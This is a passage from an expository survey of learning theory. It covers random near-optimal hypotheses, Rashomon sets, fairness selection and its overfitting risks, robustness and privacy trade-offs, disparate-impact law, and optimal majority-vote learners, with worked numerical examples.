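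They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, assigns every label without noise. The learner uses a wider network, the student, with the same number of layers. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A student computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of all the others are zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then take any value, and many students are therefore equivalent to the teacher.

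Suppose the input has 100 numbers, the teacher has 5 hidden neurons, the student has 1,000, and there are no constant terms. Copying the teacher's 5 neurons fixes 500 of the student's incoming weights and all 1,000 of its outgoing weights. A random student therefore matches the teacher with probability p of at least Q⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, although it has 101,000 weights in total. With Q = 16 possible values per weight, ln(1/p) is at most about 4,160, whereas the logarithm of the number of students is about 280,000.

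Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem then requires about 83,000 examples for a randomly drawn fitting student to have a risk below 0.05 with 95% probability. The finite-class bound, which covers every fitting student, requires 5.6 million. Beyond the required sample size, the share of fitting students with a risk above 0.05 falls exponentially. With 100,000 examples, it is less than one in 10⁶⁰, except on extremely unlikely samples.

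The guarantee depends on a narrow teacher network being able to produce the labels. If only a wide network can, p may be so small that the bound is useless. The theorem doesn't show that a narrow teacher can label real images. Even 83,000 examples is a lot for learning a function that a network with 505 weights can compute. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for two-layer networks with continuous weights, but it requires the teacher to classify inputs with a margin.

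When answers are exact numbers instead of labels, a network drawn at random from those that fit the data can have no error. Suppose a model predicts a·b·x and the correct answer is 6x. A single example, x = 2 with the answer 12, forces a·b to equal 6. Infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation, and all of them give the correct answer for every x.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove a general result of this kind. Let D be the number of parameters and D₀ the dimension of the set of parameter settings that reproduce the truth. Given at least D − D₀ + 1 examples, a randomly drawn setting that fits them all exactly is right everywhere with probability 1. In the small example, D is 2 and D₀ is 1, so two examples are enough. Each exact answer adds an equation that removes a dimension from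 the set of settings that fit, until almost nothing is left except those that reproduce the truth. Redundant parameters increase D and D₀ together, so they need not increase the number of examples required.

The conditions are demanding: the answers must contain no noise, the model must be able to reproduce the truth exactly, and its output must vary smoothly enough to have a power series. Networks with sigmoid activations satisfy the last condition, but the widely used ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, does not. With noisy answers, an exact fit reproduces the noise. Yes/no labels don't help either, because a label only shows which side of a boundary an input is on. A small error in the fit is less serious. Yoshida and colleagues show that, for models whose output cannot change too fast, parameters close to an exact fit usually have a correspondingly small error.

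Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed, allows for noise and describes how the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance does. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with an excess risk of at most ε. For small ε, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ≈ ε^λ

The exponent λ is called the real log canonical threshold. In a regular model with d parameters, where a single setting is best and the risk rises in every direction away from it, λ is d/2. In a singular model, the risk stays flat in some directions and λ can be much smaller.

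Two small models show the difference. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, and the parameters a and b are uniform between −1 and 1. For inputs of a standard size, the excess squared loss is a² + b² for the prediction a·x₁ + b·x₂ and a²b² for the prediction a·b·x. With ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal parameters fill 0.008% of the square for the first model, where λ = 1, and 5.6% for the second, where λ = 1/2. The second model's share is larger because either parameter can take any value if the other is close to zero.

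The exponent leads directly to a learning rate. With a tolerance of 1/n, the prior probability of the near-optimal parameters is about n^(−λ), so ln(1/p) is about λ·ln n. Wang and Yang prove that the average excess risk of a Gibbs learner is, with high probability, at most a constant times

( λ·ln n + ln(2/δ) + C ) / n

where C does not depend on n. They assume that the variance of the excess loss is small when the excess risk is small. This is true, for instance, for squared loss with bounded predictions and well-behaved noise, if β is a small enough multiple of n.

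For a ReLU network, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If 100 parameters are enough, λ is at most 50, even for a network with a million parameters, where the formula for regular models gives 500,000. With 100,000 examples, λ·ln(n)/n is then at most 0.006, instead of 58. As with the narrow teacher, this requires that the larger network can compute the true function exactly.

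The constant C weakens the result for practical sample sizes. In Wang and Yang's bound for filling in missing entries of a matrix, C can grow faster than λ as the model gets larger. The theorem therefore shows how the error falls once n is large enough, but it doesn't show that a given large network has that much data.

### What a random draw loses

A PAC-Bayes bound on the average risk does not rule out an unlucky draw. An average risk of 0.02 could mean that every hypothesis in the set has a risk of 0.02, or that 4% of them have a risk of 0.5 and the rest have zero risk. Bounds for a single draw, such as the one for guess-and-check, limit the risk of the hypothesis actually drawn, but they can still fail with probability up to δ. Buzaglo and colleagues can make that probability tiny only because they assume noiseless labels and a narrow teacher. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, test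 accuracy varied less between fitting networks as the sample grew, so an unlucky draw became less of a danger.

A random draw also cannot help when all the near-optimal hypotheses are bad, as in Burla and Livni's convex problem. The bounds apply only to new cases from the same source as the training data. For example, a user who draws one of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models cannot tell from its score on the standard test how well it handles sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

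In the ten-patient example, drawing from a larger set somewhat reduces average accuracy. A random exact minimiser has an excess risk of 0.08 on average and 0.12 at worst. With ε = 0.1, the set includes the best threshold, but a random draw is unlikely to pick it, and the excess risk rises to 0.10 on average and 0.20 at worst. A majority vote avoids this randomness, though in general its error rate can be up to twice the average for a single draw.

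The same person may also get different answers from different draws. If a share q of the set predicts 1 for someone, two independent draws disagree about that person with probability 2q(1 − q). For the patient with a reading of 0.5, q is 0.7, so the probability is 0.42. On average, two thresholds drawn from this set disagree about roughly one patient in six. In the loan example, the first applicant repaid, but two of the three equally accurate rules would have refused the loan, so a rule chosen at random refuses it with probability 2/3.

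This problem shrinks with more data if a perfect rule exists. The risk of every rule drawn by guess-and-check then approaches zero, as long as ln(1/p) grows more slowly than n, and two nearly perfect rules rarely disagree. The problem can persist when outcomes are noisy.

A clinic could draw one threshold and use it for everyone. The same reading would then always get the same answer, but an unlucky threshold would keep misclassifying the same range of readings. Drawing a new threshold for each patient spreads these errors across more readings, with the same average error rate. But two patients with identical readings could then get opposite answers, and a patient who disliked the first answer could ask for another draw.

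## Can a second criterion choose from the set without overfitting again?

A random draw treats all near-optimal hypotheses alike, although some may be simpler, fairer or more robust than others. A learner can instead choose the one that scores best on a second criterion. But if the learner has to estimate that criterion from a sample, the chosen hypothesis's estimated score will tend to be better than its true score, just as the lowest empirical risk tends to understate the true risk.

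### What the set offers

Training a model for several goals at once requires a formula that weighs them in advance. Heile and colleagues point out that once an algorithm has listed the near-optimal set, a simple loop through it finds the best member by any other criterion. This helps people who cannot state all their requirements beforehand, such as a doctor who has to read a decision tree to notice that it treats a dangerous symptom as reassuring. Vidal and Ferry say the central question becomes which accurate model to choose, rather than which model is most accurate.

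The bound of ε + 2Δ on excess risk holds for all members of the set at once, so using a second criterion to choose one does not weaken it. The bound does not cover how fair or robust the chosen member is.

*The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2026) compares sparse decision trees from the set with models trained directly for a particular goal, using seven measures of qualities such as fairness, robustness and privacy. The set almost always contained trees that matched or beat the specialised methods. However, the comparison takes each measure separately, so the fairest tree and the most robust tree may be different.

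The set can also contain very unfair models. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity Within Rashomon Sets*, found models that strongly favoured a protected group and others that strongly disadvantaged it, all within 1% of the best training accuracy. Requiring sparse models narrowed this range and sometimes hurt particular subgroups, so simplicity and fairness can conflict. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, conclude that developers should deliberately look for fair models rather than choose arbitrarily among accurate ones.

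### How overfitting returns

Simplicity is the safest criterion for avoiding a second round of overfitting, because the number of leaves in a tree is known exactly. A measured fairness gap, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates, depends on who is in the sample.

Suppose 200 near-optimal models all have a true gap of 0.10, and a test estimates each gap independently with a standard error of 0.03. The lowest of the 200 estimates is on average about 2.7 standard errors too low, so the model with that estimate appears to have a gap of about 0.02, but its true gap on new applicants is still 0.10.

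In practice, the estimates are rarely independent, because the models are scored on the same people. Errors that all the models share don't favour any one of them. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's apparent gap is about 0.07.

Selection does help if the models' true gaps differ. Suppose they vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the standard error of each estimate is also 0.02. With normal distributions and independent errors, the best of 200 models again appears to have a gap of about 0.02, but its true gap is about 0.06 on average. Half of the apparent improvement is real because half of the variance in the estimates comes from true differences between models.

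Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested such a search on two datasets, Adult (predicting who earns over $50,000) and the much smaller German Credit. They retrained each type of model on random resamples of the training data and, from 100 of the resulting models, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on an evaluation sample. They measured the chosen model's gap on separate test data. The table compares that model with the average of the 100. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

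| Data and model | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the choice was truly the best of 100 on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −0.045 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −0.017 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | −0.010 | +0.012 | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | −0.002 | −0.001 | 1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | −0.014 | −0.006 | 2% |
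| German Credit, random forest | −0.006 | +0.003 | 1% |

The reductions were statistically significant on Adult but not on German Credit. A random pick from 100 models would find the best one 1% of the time, and the search on German Credit did hardly better. Laufer and colleagues attribute the German Credit result to the small sample and the small initial gap.

A search can also exploit the way an analyst splits the data. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of classifier to reduce the gap between men and women, using ten random splits into training and test data. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of the other three, but on one split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A firm that reported only that split could present logistic regression as the fairest type of model, although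 it was the least fair on average. On German Credit, logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points, but a gap of 0.8 on one split.

### Three remedies and their costs

Fresh data gives an unbiased estimate for the selected model. In the example with 200 equally unfair models, a new test would show a gap of about 0.10. But the test needs enough people from every group, and none of them can have been used in training or selection. If each model approves half of the applicants, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.03 requires about 560 people from each of two groups. If one group makes up only a tenth of applicants, it requires about 3,100 people in all.

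If an analyst sees a disappointing result on the new sample and goes back for another model, the sample has been used to choose and is no longer a fresh test. Fresh data from the original source also cannot show how a model performs elsewhere. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained a logistic regression on one area of Boston and applied it to another, its gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

A correction for the number of comparisons needs no new data. For a single model chosen in advance, adding 1.64 standard errors, or 0.05, to the estimated gap gives an upper limit that holds with 95% probability. For the best of the 200, this limit would be about 0.07, which is below the true gap of 0.10. Dividing the 5% failure probability among all 200 models raises the margin to 3.48 standard errors, or 0.10. The limit is then 0.12, which is above the true gap but too high to show any improvement. Bringing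 the margin back to 0.05 would take about 4.5 times as many people.

The correction has to count every model compared, including those the analyst discarded, but it grows slowly with the number of models. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports an average of about 847,000 near-optimal trees for the COMPAS data on reoffending at a tolerance of 0.01. For that many models and the same standard error, the margin would be 0.16.

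Fixing the criterion in advance prevents an analyst from searching through definitions of fairness as well as through models. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes testing many fairness metrics and reporting only the favourable ones. Even with a single metric, the analyst can choose how to evaluate a model, and Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that this choice can greatly change the same model's fairness score. An analyst can rule this out by recording the metric, the groups and the test data beforehand, but must still account for selecting among 200 models.

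This remedy gives up part of the set's appeal, which is that users need not state all their goals in advance. The loss is limited because only estimated criteria need to be fixed beforehand. The doctor who rejects a tree after reading it relies on medical knowledge rather than a noisy score, so she can safely wait until then to object.

### Switching models after an attack

Some weaknesses appear only when a model is in use. An adversarial attack, for instance, changes inputs slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Sparse models are easy to attack because they rely on few features. Hsu, Chen and colleagues found in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that flipping one yes/no feature per case cut accuracy by at least 60 points for all but one of the near-optimal trees on three datasets.

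An organisation that has kept the near-optimal set can respond to an attack by switching to another member without retraining, which Hsu and colleagues call "reactive robustness". This works only if the new model disagrees with the old one on the attacked inputs. Where the two agree, both are right or both are wrong, so their error rates on the attacked inputs differ by at most the share on which they disagree. With yes/no answers, a model that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. So if an attack fools the old model every time, a replacement that disagrees with it on 70% of the attacked inputs is right on 70% of them.

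For linear classifiers, how much an attack on one harms another depends on the angle between their weight vectors. The most damaging attack of a given size moves each input directly against the target's weights. A second classifier whose weights point in the same direction loses just as much margin, relative to the length of its weights. At an angle of 60 degrees it loses half as much, and at 90 degrees it loses none. A second classifier that shifts the boundary without turning it therefore gives little protection.

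Hsu and colleagues altered inputs from six datasets to make the best tree misclassify them, then tested the other near-optimal trees on the altered inputs. Trees whose predictions on unaltered inputs differed more from those of the best tree tended to be more accurate on the altered ones. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

An attacker may also know some of the replacements, so Hsu and colleagues searched for changes that fooled up to ten trees at once. The attack became less effective against each tree as they targeted more of them. But the search was slow and used small samples, so a better algorithm might find stronger attacks.

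In an experiment with ten models that identify animals in photographs, switching away from the attacked model recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. Average accuracy was 97.3% before the attack. On the altered images, it was 44.0% for the model under attack and 61.7% for the other nine. The ten models shared most of their network, which may have helped the attacks to transfer.

### What the extra models reveal

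Publishing more models gives outsiders more information about the training data. Suppose each published tree shows how many training cases reach each leaf. A tree that splits on age reveals how many people are under 25, and one that splits on past offences reveals how many have a record. A tree that uses both reveals how many people under 25 have a record. Each tree's counts rule out more possible datasets, until few remain.

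Averaging the models' predictions also reveals the pattern in the data. Suppose 75% of the training cases for a given input are positive, and 80% of 1,000 near-optimal trees predict yes. A theorem by Hsu and colleagues bounds the average error when the 75% is estimated from m randomly chosen trees. The bound is 0.40 for one tree, 0.14 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. It cannot fall below 0.05, the difference between the full set's average of 80% and the true 75%.

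Learning whether a particular person was in the data is a different risk from learning a general pattern. Hsu and colleagues argue that this risk is small for large datasets, because changing one record hardly changes the near-optimal set. Their argument is weaker for small samples. With 100 records, the increase in tolerance that guarantees this stability is 0.02, as large as the whole tolerance in their privacy experiments.

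Those experiments used 100 training records and up to 200 trees per dataset. An existing attack, DRAFT, searched for a dataset consistent with the published trees, and lower reconstruction error meant greater loss of privacy. Trees chosen to differ from one another revealed more than trees similar to the best one, and trees spaced evenly through the set by distance from the best tree revealed more still. A single sparse tree revealed less than a single dense one, but the opposite was true of large collections.

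The same diversity therefore improves robustness and harms privacy. Each one-point drop in reconstruction error came with a gain in accuracy under attack of about two points on the COMPAS data and about one point on FICO, a credit-risk dataset. These figures use the best tree in each collection, so a larger collection has an advantage even if its extra trees do better only by chance. In practice, the defender also has to find out which tree is best.

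Hsu and colleagues suggest calculating two limits on the number of trees to disclose and using the smaller. One is the largest number of trees that can be disclosed before reconstruction error falls more than 35% below a baseline for the dataset. The other is the number at which the gains in robustness level off.

| Dataset | Privacy limit | Robustness levels off | Trees to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
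| COMPAS | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| FICO | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |

The 35% is only an illustration, and another threshold would change the privacy limits. An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by keeping a diverse set for its own use and publishing only a few members, as Hsu and colleagues recommend, but outsiders are then less able to check how it chose.

### Who has to search for a fairer model?

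In the United States, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it puts a protected group at an avoidable disadvantage. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a plaintiff first shows the disadvantage and the firm then argues that its business needs the practice. The plaintiff can still win by presenting an alternative that serves the business equally well with less discriminatory effect.

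Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that firms should have to look for such an alternative themselves. In another version of the article, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), they say that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. A firm that stops at the first accurate model has therefore left an avoidable harm in place. They want courts to treat a reasonable search as part of the firm's justification, and regulators to require one during development. The legal scholar Paul Ohm supports them in a review, *Debunking AI's Supposed Fairness-accuracy Tradeoff* (2024), arguing that model builders should have to do more than the bare minimum.

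Laufer and colleagues show that accuracy makes the disparity unavoidable only for very accurate models. Suppose 300 of 500 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 200 of 500 in another. A perfect rule approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Rejecting 100 applicants from the first group who would repay makes the rates equal and leaves the rule 90% accurate. A lender whose model is 85% accurate therefore cannot claim that its accuracy makes the gap unavoidable. But this fairer rule uses outcomes that no lender knows in advance, so the calculation does not prove that a usable model exists.

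A firm might also argue that the search takes too much computation. Finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, even with complete knowledge of the population, but Laufer and colleagues give an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close with the same knowledge. They conclude that the law should count an alternative only if it is significantly better, so that a firm is safe once it has come close to the best.

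Overfitting is a more serious difficulty because it affects plaintiffs too. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the good applicants in the firm's old data and everyone in the data collected since. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for future applicants. As with the memorising rule, we cannot tell from measured scores alone whether an alternative is better. A court has no held-out data, so it also has to judge whether the alternative would work on new applicants, for instance by asking whether it is much more complex than the original.

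Hindsight creates a similar problem. Two models may look equally fair during development, and the one the firm didn't choose may look fairer after a year of use. Laufer and colleagues would judge the firm's past conduct on the data it had at the time, but all the data is relevant to deciding which model to use from now on. They also oppose penalising a firm for having considered and rejected a model that turns out to be fairer. In their random-forest search on Adult, an honest firm would have rejected the model with the smallest test-data gap in 63% of cases.

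The opposite worry is that multiplicity gives firms too much freedom. A firm could keep searching until it finds a model that looks fair on one convenient data split, then report that result as proof of compliance. Black, Gillis and Hall warn that a duty to measure and reduce bias can reward this practice if the rules don't require the results to hold up on other data. Even a firm acting in good faith could spend money on an improvement that disappears once the model is in use.

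This argument supports regulating the search rather than abandoning it. Emily Black is a lead author of both the case for the duty and the warning about its abuse, and *D-Hacking* supports using multiplicity to reduce discrimination. Firms already choose among many models, whether or not the law requires them to consider fairness. Black, Gillis and Hall want them to document every analysis, register their fairness tests in advance and check the results on several splits. Courts already expect plaintiffs to show that a disparity is more than chance, and they would hold a firm's claim of fairness to the same standard.

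Even a well-run search covers only models trained on the same data to predict the same target. If the target is arrest and police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, every accurate model may share that bias. Laufer and colleagues note that a plaintiff can challenge the data or the target separately.

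## What is gained and lost when good hypotheses vote?

A learner that picks one near-optimal hypothesis makes all of that hypothesis's mistakes, whereas a vote cancels the mistakes that only a minority of voters make. In the ten-patient example with ε = 0.1, an equal vote among the near-optimal thresholds predicts 1 for readings above their median, 0.40, which is the best threshold in the class. This result was partly luck, because the two flipped labels lay on either side of 0.40. But learning theorists have proved that for some problems a well-organised vote has a better guarantee than any single hypothesis can have.

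### The price of returning one hypothesis

Suppose a class with VC dimension d contains a perfect rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all n examples has a risk of at most

(2/n) · ( d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ) )

a classic bound that Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, uses as a building block. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.026. Leaving out constants and δ, the bound is of order d·ln(n/d)/n, and on some problems a minimiser really does this badly. The best order that any learner could hope to guarantee is d/n. The two differ by a factor of ln(n/d), which is about 7 here, and for decades nobody knew whether any learner could reach d/n.

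An example shows why a learner may need a predictor from outside the class. There are 2,010 possible inputs, and each hypothesis labels exactly ten of them 1 and the rest 0, so d = 10. The ten inputs that the true rule labels 1 never occur. The other 2,000 are equally common and always labelled 0. After 10,000 examples, about 13 of these 2,000 have still not appeared. In total, about 23 inputs are missing from the sample, and the learner cannot tell which ten of them the true rule labels 1.

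A proper learner must assign the label 1 to ten inputs. Even if it chooses only inputs missing from the sample, about six of the ten will be ordinary inputs, which gives a risk of about 0.003, or three times d/n. If the number of inputs is chosen to suit each sample size, the risk of every proper learner stays of order d·ln(n/d)/n.

One possible improper learner answers 1 only for inputs it has seen with the label 1. It makes no errors here, and it does well for any source and true rule. An input that occurs with probability p causes errors only if it is absent from the sample, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected risk. This is at most 1/(en), and ten such inputs add at most 0.0004.

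Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, trace this kind of argument to Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, who used it to construct problems with many labels that only improper learners can solve. Bousquet and colleagues also show that, under general conditions, some proper learner avoids the logarithm if and only if the class has a finite dual Helly number. This is the smallest k such that every set of labelled points that no hypothesis fits has a subset of at most k points that no hypothesis fits. For thresholds k is 2, because a 1 to the left of a 0 is enough to rule out every threshold. In the example with 2,010 inputs, k is 2,001, since any 2,000 inputs can all have the label 0.

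Linear classifiers have a finite k, and when the data are perfectly separable, a well-chosen minimiser removes the logarithm without a vote. Bousquet and colleagues proved that the support vector machine, which picks the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training points, achieves the best possible order, answering a question from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book.

The logarithm can also appear when the source is fixed rather than chosen anew for each sample size. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* gives the example of rules that each label one whole number 1 and all others 0. On some source, the expected risk of a badly chosen minimiser falls only like ln(n)/n. A learner that answers 0 everywhere until it sees a label of 1 has an expected risk that falls exponentially, as p(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of the number labelled 1.

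### From thousands of voters to three

Building on work by Hans Simon, Hanneke described the first learner to achieve error of order d/n for every class. It splits the sample into four blocks and repeats the whole procedure three times on the fourth, each time adding a different pair of the other three blocks as extra training data. It keeps splitting the fourth block in this way until at most three examples remain. For 10,000 examples, this produces 2,187 overlapping subsamples, each with about two thirds of the data. The learner trains one minimiser on each subsample and takes a majority vote.

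The voters in the first repetition were trained without block 1, while all voters in the other two repetitions fit it perfectly. If the majority of the first repetition's voters makes many errors, a fair number of them fall in block 1, where every voter from the other repetitions is correct. By the usual bound for a minimiser, those other voters then make few errors on new inputs where the first majority is wrong. The whole vote is wrong only when many voters from different repetitions are wrong together, which is rare.

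Bagging, a much older and simpler method, does just as well. Breiman introduced it in 1996. The learner draws examples from its sample with replacement, trains a hypothesis on them, repeats this many times, and then takes a vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging achieves error of order d/n with 18·ln(2n/δ) voters, or 233 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Each voter needs only 2% as many draws as there are examples in the sample.

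Hanneke's proof does not carry over to bagging, because random subsamples together leave out too little data. One full-size draw misses about 37% of the examples, but ten draws together miss only about 0.005%. Larsen therefore compared bagging with an imaginary vote among the hypotheses trained on every possible draw. On examples where more than two thirds of these hypotheses are correct, a majority of a few hundred random ones is almost always correct too. The rest of the proof limits how often the correct share falls short of two thirds.

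In the simplest vote, the learner splits the sample into thirds, trains the same minimiser on each, and takes the majority of the three predictions. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that the majority vote's expected risk is of order d/n and conjectured that a matching guarantee holds with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026), with a proof that GPT-5.5 Pro helped shorten.

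### Why two voters rarely err together

The vote is wrong on an input only if at least two of the three voters are wrong. Its risk is therefore at most the sum of the three pairwise overlaps, where a pair's overlap is the probability that both voters err on the same new input.

Let p(x) be the probability, over random samples of n/3 examples, that the minimiser errs on input x. The expected risk of one voter is the average of p(x) over inputs. Two voters trained on separate thirds are independent, so both err on x with probability p(x)². Their expected overlap is the average of p(x)² over inputs.

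Inputs with a high p(x) must be rare. Suppose inputs with p(x) above a make up a share s of all cases. A third of the sample contains about sn/3 of them, and the minimiser gets all of these right. The bound for a single minimiser, applied to this region alone, limits its error rate there to order d·ln(sn/d)/(sn). But the average error rate in the region is above a, so s must be at most of order d·ln(e/a)/(an).

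The table gives the resulting values for one voter and for a pair in units of d/n, omitting constants and the slowly growing factor ln(e/a).

| p(x) | Largest possible share of inputs | Added to one voter's risk | Added to the overlap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| About 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| About 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| About 1/16 | 16 | 1 | 1/16 |

One voter's risk can grow by the same amount at every level, and the logarithm arises because there are about log₂(n/d) levels before the share of inputs reaches 100%. The last column adds up to less than 1 however many levels there are, and the omitted factor changes only the constant. The expected overlap is therefore of order d/n, and so is the expected risk of the vote.

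This average could still hide occasional bad samples. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy therefore bounded the probability that q new inputs all fall in the overlap of two voters' errors. They add the inputs one at a time and repeat the argument above, each time considering only samples on which the voter errs on all the earlier inputs. With q close to ln(1/δ), this shows that the vote's risk is at most

10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

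with probability at least 1 − δ.

Training the three voters on separate thirds of the sample is important because shared examples make them more likely to err on the same inputs. Simon had proposed training them on the first third, the first two thirds and the whole sample, which gives two of them more data. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that this version can have a risk of order d·ln(ln(n/d))/n, which is slightly worse than the best order.

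### What the constants leave of the guarantee

The proofs show how risk falls as the sample grows, but their constants are very large. The table compares the guarantees for d = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| Learner | Voters for 10,000 examples | Bound on the risk for 10,000 examples | Examples before the bound falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minimiser | 1 | 0.026 | About 135 |
| Hanneke's vote | 2,187 | 2.9 | About 28,600 |
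| Bagging | 233 | Constant not given | Constant not given |
| Three separate thirds | 3 | 13,000 | About 130 million |

A risk bound above 1 is uninformative. The bound for Hanneke's vote has a constant of 1,800 and falls below the bound for a single minimiser only when n exceeds about 10⁴³⁰. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a vote to beat a single minimiser at ordinary sample sizes. A vote's true risk may be far below its bound, but showing this for a particular problem requires test data.

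### When no perfect rule exists

If every hypothesis makes errors, the best possible rate depends on how many. Let R* be the lowest risk in the class. Leaving out constants and δ, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, compare these limits on the excess risk:

- for any minimiser, √(R*·d·ln(1/R*)/n) + d·ln(n/d)/n
- for the best conceivable learner, √(R*·d/n) + d/n

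With a large sample, the first term dominates and the two differ by a factor of √ln(1/R*), which is about 1.3 when the best hypothesis errs on 20% of cases and 2.1 when it errs on 1%. The possible gain is therefore small for noisy problems. This agrees with the fundamental theorem, by which ERM has the best order when R* is not treated separately.

Proper learners cannot avoid this factor in general. The class of hypotheses that label exactly ten inputs 1 is again an example. If every label is 0 and ten of the inputs occur slightly less often than the rest, the best hypothesis puts its ten errors on these rarer inputs. A proper learner has to guess which inputs these are from the counts in the sample, but some of the many ordinary inputs will look just as rare by chance. An improper learner can answer 0 everywhere and make no errors.

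Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm avoids the factor by searching the near-optimal set for two hypotheses that disagree. Suppose two hypotheses each have a risk of 0.10 and disagree on 8% of cases. Exactly one is wrong wherever they disagree, so these cases account for 0.08 of their combined risk of 0.20. The remaining 0.12 comes from cases where both are wrong, and because each of these counts twice, they make up 6% of all cases. On the 92% of cases where the two agree, each has an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 10% overall, so the learner has found a region where the problem is easier.

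In each round, the algorithm finds the lowest empirical risk γ, collects the hypotheses whose risk is within a set tolerance of γ, and looks for a pair that disagrees on at least a share γ/ln(1/γ) of the examples. For γ = 0.10, that share is 4.3%. The next round uses fresh examples from the region where the two hypotheses in every earlier pair agree.

If a round finds no such pair, all the near-optimal hypotheses make almost the same predictions. Differences between their risks then depend on very few cases, so the sample gives accurate estimates of them and an ordinary minimiser no longer incurs the extra factor. If pairs keep turning up, the lowest risk in the remaining region falls each round until it is so low that the extra factor does no harm there.

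Finally, the algorithm trains one minimiser on examples where every pair agrees and another on examples where some pair disagrees. For a new input, it checks the pairs and uses the corresponding minimiser. The region of disagreement covers at most 8R* of all cases. If its share is v, about vn examples fall in it, and the second minimiser's excess risk within the region is of order √(d/(vn)). Because the region makes up only a share v of cases, this adds √(vd/n) overall, which is within the target of √(R*·d/n).

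Hanneke and colleagues also train an ordinary minimiser and use held-out data to choose between the two minimisers, so the final rule is not strictly a vote. Their bound has the best order except when R* is very small, where its second term contains a factor of ln⁵(n/d), which is about 16,000 for n = 10,000 and d = 10.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, August 2026) removed this factor and gave the first learner whose error guarantee has the best possible order at every noise level. To label a new input, the method tries both possible labels and picks one using a rule designed for leave-one-out prediction, where the learner predicts each label from all the other examples. The rule makes few more errors than the best hypothesis on the same points. The proof that it exists uses minimisers fitted to random halves of the data. The learner averages such rules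 over growing portions of the sample and rounds the result to a yes/no answer.

The constants are huge here too. For R* = 0.1, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, Mathiasen and colleagues' bound on the excess risk falls below 1 only after more than 6 × 10¹⁶ examples.

On a fixed source, a different learner can beat a minimiser by much more than a logarithmic factor. For an infinite class with finite VC dimension, minimisers are only guaranteed in general an excess risk that eventually falls faster than 1/√n. Hanneke and Moran (2026) proved in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that the best learners achieve an almost exponential rate on some of these classes, including the class of rules that each label exactly one whole number as 1. These learners use winning strategies for certain infinite games, so the gain does not come from voting alone.

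### Averaging numerical predictions

With squared loss, combining hypotheses can help more, because an average can lie between two predictions. Suppose a label is +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise, and the class contains only the constant predictions +1 and −1. A wrong prediction is off by 2, so its loss is 4.

| Prediction | Risk under squared loss |
|---|---|
| +1 | 0.45 · 4 = 1.8 |
| −1 | 0.55 · 4 = 2.2 |
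| Average of the two, 0 | 1.0 |
| Best constant, 0.1 | 0.99 |

With 100 examples, the minimiser picks −1 whenever fewer than 50 labels are +1. This happens in roughly one sample in seven and gives an excess risk of 0.4. The average of the two hypotheses can be computed without data and has a lower risk than either.

Under squared loss, the risk of an average equals the average risk of its members minus their average squared distance from it. Here that is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The risk of the average is therefore never higher than the members' average risk, and the reduction is largest when the members disagree most. The average can still have a higher risk than the best member. If the label were +1 with probability 0.9, predicting +1 would have a risk of 0.4, while the equal average would still have a risk of 1.0, so the weights have to depend on the data.

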